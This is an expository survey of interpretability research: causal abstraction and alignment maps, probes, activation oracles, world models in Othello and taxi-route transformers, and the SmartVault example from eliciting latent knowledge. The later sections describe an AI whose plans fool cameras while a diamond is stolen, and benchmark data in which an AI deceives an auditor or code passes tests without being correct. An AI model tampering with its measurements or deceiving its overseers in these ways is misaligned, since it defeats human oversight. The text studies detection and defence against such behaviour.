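*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* illustrates the idea with a small network that receives two pairs of numbers. It should answer "yes" if the numbers are equal in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm would check each pair and then compare the two results. One unit in the network subtracts the second number from the first, another subtracts the first from the second, and both replace negative results with zero. These two units therefore have the same value exactly when the numbers in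 the first pair are equal.

A researcher can test whether the units play the same part as the algorithm's first check:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as 3, 3, 5, 5. The two units hold 0 and 0.
2. Run it on a source input, such as 1, 2, 4, 4. The units hold 0 and 1.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite the units with 0 and 1.
4. Make the corresponding change to the algorithm by switching its result for the first pair from "match" to "no match". Its answer becomes "no".
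5. See whether the network's answer is also "no".

Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs. The share of cases in which the network gives the algorithm's answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. More generally, let τ translate the network's states into the algorithm's, and let ω translate changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network when

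τ(network after change *i*) = algorithm after change ω(*i*)

for every permitted change *i*. Rosen's modelling relation also required two routes to end in the same place, but only for a system that nobody had disturbed.

Larger networks often spread information about one variable across many units. Atticus Geiger and colleagues therefore developed distributed alignment search, which learns an invertible function φ, called an alignment map. It converts a layer's activations into a new list of the same length, in which the variable has its own positions. Researchers swap the numbers in those positions, then apply φ in reverse to recover the original units. Training adjusts φ until the swaps change the network's output as the algorithm predicts.

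### Matching any network with any algorithm

If φ can be any invertible function, this test is almost empty. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task then abstracts any network, provided that:

- someone could in principle list all the possible inputs one by one, as with strings of text;
- different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer;
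- every layer has some pattern of activations that would produce each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order; and
- the network performs the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and the model has to answer "Juana". A candidate algorithm for the task first works out the order of the names. With a flexible enough map, this algorithm matched language models perfectly even when their weights were still random. The models with random weights couldn't do the task at all, so the match occurred even without the last of the five assumptions.

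Restricting φ to linear maps makes the test much more informative. In a model with 410 million parameters, the score with linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible map scored nearly perfectly throughout. But there is growing evidence that networks don't store all their variables linearly, and a linear map could miss the others. Allowing more complex maps makes the test less informative, and nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

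It also helps to require that the map work on new material. When the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, the flexible map did badly. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

The result resembles Newman's objection to relying on structure alone. The existence of some alignment map shows little more than that the network keeps its inputs distinct and can produce every output. We need a reason to allow some maps and exclude others, just as we needed a reason to count doors and exclude made-up "links" between the four rooms. Interventions add something that Newman's case lacked, because the swaps change what the network does. But if φ is unrestricted, the researcher can decide which changes to the activations count as changing the variable.

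### When a linear map misleads

Even a linear map can make an idle part of a network look important. In the greenhouse example, let *a* be the activation of the "subtract 20" unit, which has no effect on the vents, and let *b* be the activation of the other unit, which opens the vents when *b* is above zero. Suppose the engineer uses an invertible linear map to re-express the pair as *a* and *b* − *a*.

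At a reading of 24, *a* is 4 and *b* − *a* is −4. She replaces *a* with 14, its value at a reading of 34, and converts back to the original units. This makes *b* 14 − 4 = 10, so the vents open. The reverse swap shuts them. Because her conversion also changed *b*, the working unit, she would be wrong to conclude from these swaps that the vents depend on *a*, the idle one.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing in language models. One of the paper's maps made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Swapping in the state for "woman" where the sentence said "man" made "are" more likely and "is" less likely. English has no such rule, so it is implausible that the model follows one.

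Their other main example is easier to mistake for a real finding. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens, and researchers had suggested that language models might do something similar. A linear map seemed to find the carried one in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Replacing it with the corresponding state from a sum without a carry, if successful, changes the answer from 91 to 81. But when the team removed the two dimensions the map found, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. The model apparently hardly needed them, though networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts. *Refit the Probe* also cautions that removing a single direction from a model's activations does not test whether that direction is necessary.

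### Harding's three criteria

Researchers therefore need to combine different kinds of evidence. Suppose a language model judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks what would have to be true for such an explanation to be right. She proposes three criteria, based on conditions that many philosophers accept:

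- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property, here the part of speech.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

A successful probe is enough to establish the information criterion. If H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations, then

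information ≥ H(Z) − the probe's average loss,

with everything measured in bits. For example, if half the words in a test are verbs, H(Z) is 1 bit, and an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about whether a word is a verb. A probe that fails doesn't show that the information is missing, because a better probe might find it.

To test whether a system uses a piece of information, a researcher removes it and checks whether the system performs worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers extract the information, so Harding requires the removal to make every plausible probe's predictions of the property less certain. The removal should also leave other information intact.

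In the greenhouse, the "subtract 20" unit meets the information criterion but fails the use criterion, because it has no effect on the vents. The second unit meets the use criterion, because holding it at zero would keep the vents shut on hot days. It can also be wrong about whether the air is too hot, as it was on the sunny afternoon, so the owner can say it meets all three criteria.

The technician can make the same argument for "the reading is above 28". The second unit carries that information perfectly, the controller uses it, and a loose wire could make the unit wrong. The engineer also can't remove the unit's information about the air while leaving its information about the reading, because the unit gets information about the air only through the reading.

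As on the function view, the choice between these contents depends on the controller's task. Harding lets researchers stipulate the task so that they can test for representations without first solving the grounding problem. *Representation in large language models* objects that a general account of representation should not depend on a task. The objection is reasonable, but Harding's approach has the practical advantage of making researchers state the task they have in mind.

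### Reading out beliefs and goals

Most of these methods look for one property at a time. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants to read out propositional attitudes, such as believing or desiring something that can be true or false. If researchers find that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a model, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers would also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition, because believing that a war has started is very different from having that as a goal.

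Chalmers proposes thought logging, in which a separate system would record an AI's most important attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might show the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. He uses a broad notion of attitude, which covers even a thermostat's representation of the temperature, to avoid arguments about whether AI systems have minds.

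He reviews four existing methods and finds that none of them can produce such a log:

| Method | How it works | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Researchers disrupt a run, then restore parts of it to see which bring back the answer | It handles one fact at a time, and its results can depend on wording |
| Probes | A small model predicts a property or proposition from activations | Each proposition usually needs its own probe and known answers, and goals are hard to cover |
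| Sparse autoencoders | A second network re-expresses activations as a few active features out of many | Features mostly correspond to concepts rather than whole propositions or attitudes |
| Chains of thought | The model writes out its reasoning | The text is often an inaccurate or incomplete account of the internal process |

Causal tracing shows how fragile the results can be. Researchers used it to find where a model stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, then edited that part so the model would answer "Rome" instead. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't answer "the Eiffel Tower". This makes it doubtful that the researchers had found a belief about the tower rather than a link from one phrase to another.

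Some methods can detect some propositions as well as concepts. Chalmers describes a system by Feng and colleagues that uses one probe for names, one for countries, and a third to detect which name goes with which country. The system can read out that Greg lives in Italy without a separate probe for that fact, but it works only in a small, highly regular domain.

If content depends on the environment, as many philosophers think, a log also needs information from outside the system. Chalmers suggests giving the logging system the relevant facts about the environment, or limiting the log to content that depends only on internal states. For the greenhouse controller, the first approach requires deciding whether the relevant fact is the air temperature or the reading. The second might produce a log good enough to predict when the vents will open, but it wouldn't settle whether the controller was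 wrong about the air temperature.

### Readouts that answer in words

Researchers have since trained language models to answer questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents a model that receives another model's activations at reserved places in its prompt, together with a question in ordinary language. A researcher can ask any question without training a new probe for it, but the answer may be fluent and still wrong.

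Researchers can check an oracle by asking it about information they trained into the model themselves. For example, they train a model on a secret word that it doesn't reveal in its output, then ask the oracle for the word. The tests in *Activation Oracles* also included biographical facts and changes in behaviour that researchers had introduced by further training.

Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, used secret words to find out when to trust an oracle's answers. They compared five methods of estimating confidence on four oracles, with 6,000 samples for each combination of method and oracle. If the person checking could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one worked best. Otherwise, the best guide was how often the oracle gave the same answer in twenty attempts. Asking the oracle to state its confidence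 as a number gave no useful signal.

A concept may be present in a model's activations even if an oracle doesn't mention it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) separates what the activations contain from what the oracle can report, and finds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. An auditor who asks an oracle whether a model is hiding something therefore can't treat "no" as proof that it isn't.

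Another approach uses questions with a known intermediate step. To name the currency of the country whose capital is Warsaw, for example, a model might first work out that the country is Poland. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) scores readouts by whether they recover the intermediate concept that a fill-in-the-blank question requires, and compares its method with Oracle Lens on the same activations. This approach avoids planting anything, but it assumes that the model goes through the expected step. If the model associates "Warsaw" directly with "zloty", a readout that doesn't mention Poland may be correct.

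Natural language autoencoders can learn without known answers. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes how one model turns an activation into a written description and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from it. Researchers train the two models together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. The descriptions are readable and informative, but they contain false claims about the text the original model received, and further training doesn't make these errors less frequent.

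That isn't surprising, because a description can help with reconstruction without being true. If both models used "frost" for the greenhouse state "14 and 6", the second could reconstruct the state perfectly. Similarly, in Putnam's shuffled rooms, every record stays true as long as the reinterpretation is consistent. Both models start as copies of the original, so they probably use words normally at first. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not people would understand the descriptions correctly.

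### What would make a readout valid?

A measurement procedure is valid if it measures what its users say it measures. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes applying the axioms and statistical methods of measurement theory to AI systems. It starts from the hypothesis that these systems have stable latent attributes, properties that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from what they can observe.

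Regnault's comparisons of thermometers made sense only if a bath has one temperature at a time. The corresponding hypothesis may be false for some of what researchers want to read out of a model. If a model stores a fact in different ways for different prompts, two probes could give different results for what it "believes" and both be accurate about the states they measured.

Tal's distinction between indications and outcomes applies to probes. A probe's output of 34 is an indication, while "the controller represents the air as being at 34 °C" is an outcome. Inferring the outcome from the indication requires a model of the whole procedure, including where the labels came from, what the probe could have memorised, and whether the controller uses the state. Control tasks and interventions test parts of that model.

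Tests with planted secrets show that an oracle works where researchers already know the answer. An oracle that reliably finds secret words may still be much worse at finding a goal that nobody planted. Similarly, mercury and alcohol thermometers agree at their fixed points, 0 and 100 °C, but disagree in between. For both oracles and thermometers, agreement between different readouts is better evidence, provided that their errors are independent.

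Researchers also need to test cases in which the quantities a state might represent have different values, such as the sunny afternoon. A probe that the engineer trained on air temperatures will then read ten degrees too high. Its disagreement with the shaded thermometer could be evidence that the controller makes mistakes, so before discarding the probe, she has to check how the controller uses its two units and what the controller was scored against during training.

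## Does a model that predicts well contain a model of what produced its data?

The greenhouse engineer can tell that a probe reads ten degrees too high only because she has a second thermometer in the shade. Researchers have no comparable check on most of what a language model's states might be about. They therefore also train models on small worlds, such as board games and street maps, where a short program can compute the true state at every step. They can then measure how closely a model's internal states match the true state, and test whether the model relies on that match.

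Much of this research asks whether predictive models contain "world models". *MetaOthello* (2026) gives a working definition of a world model as an internal representation from which someone could reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. Other researchers use the phrase for a network built to predict the results of an agent's actions.

### A board recovered from lists of moves

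Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which are filled at the start. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and every trapped disc changes colour. Black can open at C5, for example, because the white disc at D5 lies between C5 and a black disc at E5. A disc may change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on which square.

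Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model, Othello-GPT, received each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, with no information about the rules or which squares are next to each other. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the team removed every game that opened at C5, about a quarter of all possible games, from the training data.

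The team then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong in every layer, compared with about 27% for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong in the best layer. They still got about 26% wrong on the untrained network, so the probes' own computation doesn't alone explain the low error rate.

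Li and colleagues tested whether the model used this board by editing it. Partway through a game, they adjusted the activations until the probe's reading of one square changed, then let the model finish its calculation. They listed the model's most probable moves, taking as many as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves on the list plus the legal moves missing from it. Over 1,000 boards, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Each wrong move counts twice, because it also leaves out a legal one, so 0.12 amounts to about one wrong move in every 17 boards.

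On another 1,000 boards, the model averaged 0.06 errors with the edits and 2.59 without them. No legal game can reach these boards, so the model could not have learned responses to them one by one.

This is good evidence that the model exploits a correspondence between its states and the board, because its predictions follow whatever board those states encode. In 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng cited the experiments to support the claim that language models build world models, and connected this with a qualified kind of understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the board representation has a role in prediction, but argues that calling it a world model adds no evidence of understanding.

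### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT's board representation was "nonlinear in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had done poorly because of how the squares were labelled. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" reached about 75% accuracy, while those for "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" is the colour of the player about to move, reached 99.6%.

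Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two sets of labels, but the translation takes a multiplication. Let *m* be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let *t* be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. Then

*m* × *t* = 1 for a black disc, and −1 for a white one.

No weighted sum of *m* and *t* separates the black discs from the white ones, so a linear probe can't compute a disc's colour from them. A probe with a hidden layer can multiply *m* and *t*, which is presumably how the earlier probes succeeded with less suitable labels. Someone who had tried only linear probes for black and white might have concluded that the model had no accurate representation of the board.

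The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a single vector to the activations in each layer, and got an average of 0.10 errors. Erasing a disc the same way gave an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

A high score could still come mostly from the easy part of the task, since a move list shows directly which squares are filled and who filled them. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with a board on which no disc ever changes colour. If ignoring the changes gets a fraction *f* of the squares right and a probe gets *a* right, the probe has closed

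(*a* − *f*)/(1 − *f*)

of the gap. With *f* at 0.8, for example, a probe at 0.95 has closed three quarters of it. On Othello-GPT, the linear "mine" and "yours" probe scored 0.99 and closed 92% of the gap, so the model's states also carry most of what the colour changes add.

The result also holds for other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. All seven reached up to 99% accuracy in tests that linked their features to the board without labelled examples, and their board features were very similar. Agreement between models doesn't determine what their states represent, but the researchers could also compare those states with the board.

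*MetaOthello* makes the comparison harder to pass by varying the rules of the game, so that the same sequence of moves leads to different boards. These sequences can distinguish an internal state that tracks the moves from one that tracks the board.

### Taking a shortcut

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) sums up earlier research as describing a model that first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model sometimes arrived at the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes recovered the whole board. This happened more often as the game went on. Late in a game, few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move, so the model may not need the whole board. It could, for instance, check whether an empty square has the right neighbours.

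Othello-GPT still uses its internal board in these positions. Editing that board late in the game still changed the model's predictions as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors. The model seems to use both an accurate board and some shortcuts, and one couldn't tell from its moves alone which it was using.

### Legal turns on an impossible map

A model's legal moves can be weak evidence that it tracks anything. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns fill up only near the end of the game.

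Vafa and colleagues instead compare the sequences of several moves that a model allows after different histories. If two histories lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should allow some continuation after one but not the other. They tested this on transformers trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride had a starting point, a destination and a series of directions, such as north or southeast, across a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with varied street lengths, and a third from random wandering.

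| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Same state, same continuations | Different states, different continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Varied shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The last two columns give precision and recall, and a perfect model would score 1 on both. The shortest-route model found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places. But when two routes had reached the same corner with the same destination, it usually allowed different continuations after each.

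The team also drew the street map implied by the directions of the random-route model, which had the best scores. Their procedure used real streets wherever it could and added others only when a route required them. The resulting map resembled no real city. Some streets labelled northwest ran east, and others could exist only as flyovers above other streets. Occasional errors alone don't explain this, because real routes with errors added at the model's error rate produced a map much closer to Manhattan's.

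Vafa and colleagues tested the models with detours, sometimes replacing a model's chosen direction with the legal one to which it assigned the lowest probability. Replacing 1% of choices reduced the shortest-route model's share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 6%. The random-route model still completed 51% of its routes with three quarters of its choices replaced.

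Othello-GPT showed a similar pattern. The version trained on random games did well on the continuation tests and handled forced moves, but a version trained on championship games did badly on both. Expert players and drivers taking the shortest route visit a narrow range of positions, so a model can predict their moves well without learning how the rest of the board or city fits together.

### Good maps, lost drivers

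A model with an accurate map can still take an impossible turn if it is wrong about where it is. *World Modeling in Transformers* examined the random-route model's internal states to distinguish this kind of error from an inaccurate map. It found that 99.6% of intersections had a characteristic pattern of activations that identified them at least 90% of the time. The states also encoded most of the connections between intersections. When the researchers supplied the pattern for one intersection and then a direction, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 76.6% of streets, and was among the five that grew most for 93.3%.

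To test whether the model used the position encoded in its activations, the researchers placed the taxi one move from its destination and edited the activations to represent it at another corner, also one move away but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the move that would have been right from the other corner. It chose that move in 8% of cases when the researchers substituted a random intersection, and never without an edit.

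The model also has what the researchers call a goal compass, a circular pattern that encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

They attribute the failures mostly to interference. The patterns for more than 4,500 intersections share a small part of the model's activation space, so they overlap. Training almost never included long rides that are still far from their destination, and on these rides the signal for the current intersection weakens. The pattern for another intersection can then take over, and the model may make a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual location. Many mix-ups do no harm, because the overlap is greatest between intersections that allow the same turns.

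Strengthening the correct position after every move increased the share of fully legal rides from 91.5% to 97.3% and the success rate on detours from 63.1% to 71.9%. Results on the continuation test also improved. In 94 pairs of routes that had failed that test, the model's states still encoded the same, correct intersection at the end of both routes.

This reply is convincing about the random-route model. Its states match the street network, it uses that match, and the map that Vafa and colleagues drew reflected errors in position as well as whatever map the model had. But more than a quarter of the detoured rides still went wrong after the repairs.

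The reply also does not change the verdict on the shortest-route model. Only 12.7% of its intersections passed the same 90% test, and a probe recovered 23.5% of its street connections, compared with 89.2% for the random-route model. The shortest-route model does have a working goal compass, so its correspondence with Manhattan is partial. It can head in roughly the right direction but does not reliably identify the corner it has reached.

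### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A scientist who understands a system can apply that understanding to new questions about it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this into a test of what a model has learned:

1. Choose a candidate account of the world, such as Newton's, on which the state of a solar system consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
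2. Make up small sets of questions and answers in which the answer depends only on that state.
3. Train the model a little further on one of these sets.
4. Check whether, on new cases, it gives similar answers for similar states and different answers for different ones.
5. Repeat with many sets, starting from the original model each time.

A transformer trained on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. But across 100 small datasets, it often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in very similar ones.

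The team then trained it to give the force on each planet. Newton's law for the force between a planet of mass *m*₁ and a sun of mass *m*₂ at distance *r* is

F = G*m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where G is a constant. The model's forces were poor, even for our own solar system. The researchers also searched for the formula that best fitted its answers in five separate samples of solar systems, and got a different formula each time. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When they gave a learner the true state instead, the same search recovered Newton's law in every sample.

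The 2025 study applied the same kind of test to Othello, and its results at first seem to contradict the probes. When the researchers trained models further to output the board, the models often got squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. All five types of network tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal moves. The taxi model grouped intersections in much the same way.

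The results are compatible because the adaptation test measures which distinctions a model relies on when it learns something new from a few examples, and probes and edits don't measure this. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict legal moves, so distinctions that don't affect which moves are legal next may have little influence on that learning, even if a probe can detect them.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

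Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit model failed partly because of how positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so at the start of training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones. After training, the model had recovered the order of the bins only roughly, with an R² of 0.86, and a smooth circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. A model that can't recover distances accurately is unlikely to learn a force that depends on them.

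Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the model could use. With 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With only two positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force.

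Two positions are enough because Newton's laws relate a planet's next position to its present and previous ones. Over a short interval *d*,

next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + *d*² × acceleration.

Suppose one coordinate of a planet's position goes from 10 to 12. Without any force, it would next be 14. If it is 13.5, the missing 0.5 is the effect of gravity, and a model given only the 10 and the 12 has to compute that correction. A model given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton.

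The ellipse-fitting model also predicted better, because using many positions made it less sensitive to noise. In this case, the better predictor was further from the law that produced its data. Its states still correspond closely to the geometry of each orbit, but much less precisely to the forces that cause it.

The reply explains much of the original failure, but it doesn't overturn the result. Liu and colleagues used linear probes instead of the adaptation test, so we still don't know whether their two-position model would apply Newton's law to a new task. They also fixed the sun's mass, so gravitational acceleration in their simulations depends only on the planet's position, and their model never had to learn how acceleration changes with that mass.

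### Distances that are reliable only nearby

Researchers can compute the true state of a board game or a simulated orbit exactly, but world models that generate video are harder to check. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited 163 papers that present these or related systems. They found only 6 papers whose systems let users query the state of objects or physical parameters while the model runs.

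In the Push-T task, a round agent has to push a T-shaped block into a given position and angle. This is a middle case because the model works from images, but a simulator keeps track of the objects. LeWorldModel, a recent world model that predicts the results of actions, turns each image into a list of 192 numbers. To plan, it predicts the list that each possible series of actions would lead to and chooses the series whose final list is closest to the goal image's list. The success of these plans depends on whether lists that are close together represent scenes that are actually similar.

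Hu and colleagues ranked pairs of scenes twice, once by the distance between the two scenes' lists and once by how much their true states differed. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.13. They concluded that the true state barely influences the model's internal distances.

Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, got the same overall figure, but found that it hid a large difference between near and distant pairs:

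| Pairs of scenes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| All | 0.13 |
| Nearest 0.1% | 0.57 |
| Nearest 5% | 0.41 |
| The remaining pairs | 0.11 |

The internal distances rise quickly at first and then level off. In an image 224 pixels wide, moving the block by 16 pixels produces 59% of the typical distance between two unrelated scenes, and moving it by 32 pixels produces 88%. Levelling off lowers a rank correlation only if larger moves don't always give larger distances. This can happen beyond 32 pixels, where the distances are so close together that small influences from other features of the scene can change their order.

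The block influences the distances. Moving it by one pixel changes the list about three times as much as moving the agent by one pixel. Bhosikar and colleagues found that copying only the block's position and angle from one scene into another reproduced 99% of the average squared distance between the two scenes' lists.

The correspondence is therefore local, with these distances reliable only between nearby positions. The planner is designed to choose actions by comparing them. Near the goal, they can help it make the final adjustments, but further away they give little indication of which of two wrong positions is closer to the goal.

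## Does a system track the world or only its sensors?

In Push-T, a simulator records the block's true position, so researchers can compare it with a model's internal states. Outside simulations, people often have only sensor readings, and a model trained on those readings may have better information than they do about what the sensors miss.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how to get such a model to report what it knows. Their example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. An AI system runs its many locks and other devices in three steps:

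1. A network called the predictor receives the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments.
3. The system searches through many series of actions and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best.

The search may settle on actions that leave a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while a robber takes the real one, and the predicted footage would still look perfect. More cameras would help, but the same search could find actions that fool them too. Christiano and colleagues favour independent sensors, but they don't want the diamond's safety to depend on constantly adding more to guard against the vault's own AI.

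*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposes using the internal states of the predictor, the network that predicts what the camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond, the predictor must somehow have inferred that the picture will be there. A second network, the reporter, could read the predictor's internal states and answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

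This can work only if the predictor's states differ between a real diamond and a pictured one. The greenhouse controller is in the same state whether the air is hot or the sun is on the thermometer, so no reporter could use that state to tell which is happening. The predictor has an advantage because it receives the planned actions as well as the footage. Its inputs can therefore differ even when the footage is the same, for example if one plan blocks the camera and another doesn't.

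### A thousand correct answers

People can train the reporter only on episodes they understand. Suppose they let a weak AI run the vault for 1,000 episodes, and correctly label each one according to whether the diamond was still there at the end:

| What happened | Episodes | What a viewer concludes | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stayed, and the camera showed it | 600 | Still there | Still there |
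| A robber took it, and the camera showed an empty pedestal | 380 | Gone | Gone |
| A robber clumsily taped a photograph over the lens, then took it | 20 | Gone | Gone |

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training might produce. The direct translator finds the predictor's states about the diamond and puts them into words. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from seeing the predicted footage and actions. Both give the correct answer in all 1,000 episodes, so they have the same training loss on these labels.

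Then a stronger AI finds a plan that would fool any viewer, which is the kind of case the owner wanted a reporter for. The predictor's states encode that the diamond is gone and that the camera will show it in place. The direct translator answers "gone", but the human simulator answers "still there".

Mistakes in the labels would make training favour the human simulator. If viewers had missed five of the taped photographs and labelled those episodes "still there", the direct translator would score 995, while the human simulator would copy the mistakes and still score 1,000.

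This task is an engineering version of the problem of distance. The 1,000 labels fit the state of the diamond and the viewer's conclusion equally well. Shea's test, which looks for the correlation that would most improve performance if it were stronger, can't decide between them because both correlations are already perfect in training.

Two greenhouse controllers that learned from different thermometers could end up with identical weights, and then no experiment on the controllers would tell them apart. The engineer is better off than the philosopher in one way, because the two reporters work differently and will disagree in some episodes. But to find out which one she has, she needs an episode in which the camera image would be misleading and she still knows where the diamond is.

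### Labels that a viewer would get wrong

The obvious remedy is to create such episodes on purpose. Christiano and colleagues test remedies with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for any coherent scenario in which it fails.

The builder could have a person operate the vault, secretly tamper with the camera, and then label the episode. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would make mistakes in training. The breaker answers that training might instead produce a reporter that imitates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would answer correctly in all these episodes but still miss a trick that depends on physics nobody knows.

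AI assistants could teach people the missing physics. But discovering facts by training a network may take much less effort than explaining them to people by any method, so the predictor could keep using facts that its owners can't learn with reasonable effort.

The builder's boldest proposal is for people to adopt whichever model of the world predicts best and use it to label the episodes. The breaker replies that this model may not include diamonds or robbers. If it describes only the positions of atoms, someone still has to translate those positions into an answer about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch and suspect real mismatches would be much messier than the one between atoms and diamonds.

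This standard is strict, since a method fails it if there is even one consistent story in which the method doesn't work, however unlikely the story is. The argument for it is that methods which depend on people outsmarting the AI could fail soon after AI systems overtake people, leaving little time to find replacements. But a method that fails this standard might still work on most real systems, and finding out requires experiments.

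### Tampering in four datasets

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built an early test of this kind. Each example in their four datasets is a text with several yes-or-no measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In the trusted examples, every measurement is correct. In the untrusted examples, the measurements are sometimes all positive even though the outcome didn't occur, which the paper calls a fake positive. A detector has to tell fake positives from real ones without seeing the true answers for untrusted examples.

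One dataset represents the vault in short computer programs. A list holds an object called a diamond, and lines of code written for a "protector" and a "robber" change the list. Three measurements check the shine of the shiniest object, the hardness of the hardest, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. A robber might remove the diamond while an equally hard rock keeps the hardness measurement positive. The training set has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. The untrusted programs include about 2,000 fake positives and 8,000 real positives.

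The other datasets contain instructions for altering a text, functions that can pass their tests without being correct, and stories about an AI that may deceive an auditor about its profits.

Roger and colleagues scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. They also trained a model on the true answers to see how well a detector could do.

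Their most interesting method is to look for traces of failed tampering. If a robber fakes two measurements and forgets the third, the measurements disagree. The team trained a probe to recognise the model's internal states that accompany such disagreement, then applied it to examples in which every measurement was positive. The method works if successful tampering produces internal states similar enough to those of failed tampering.

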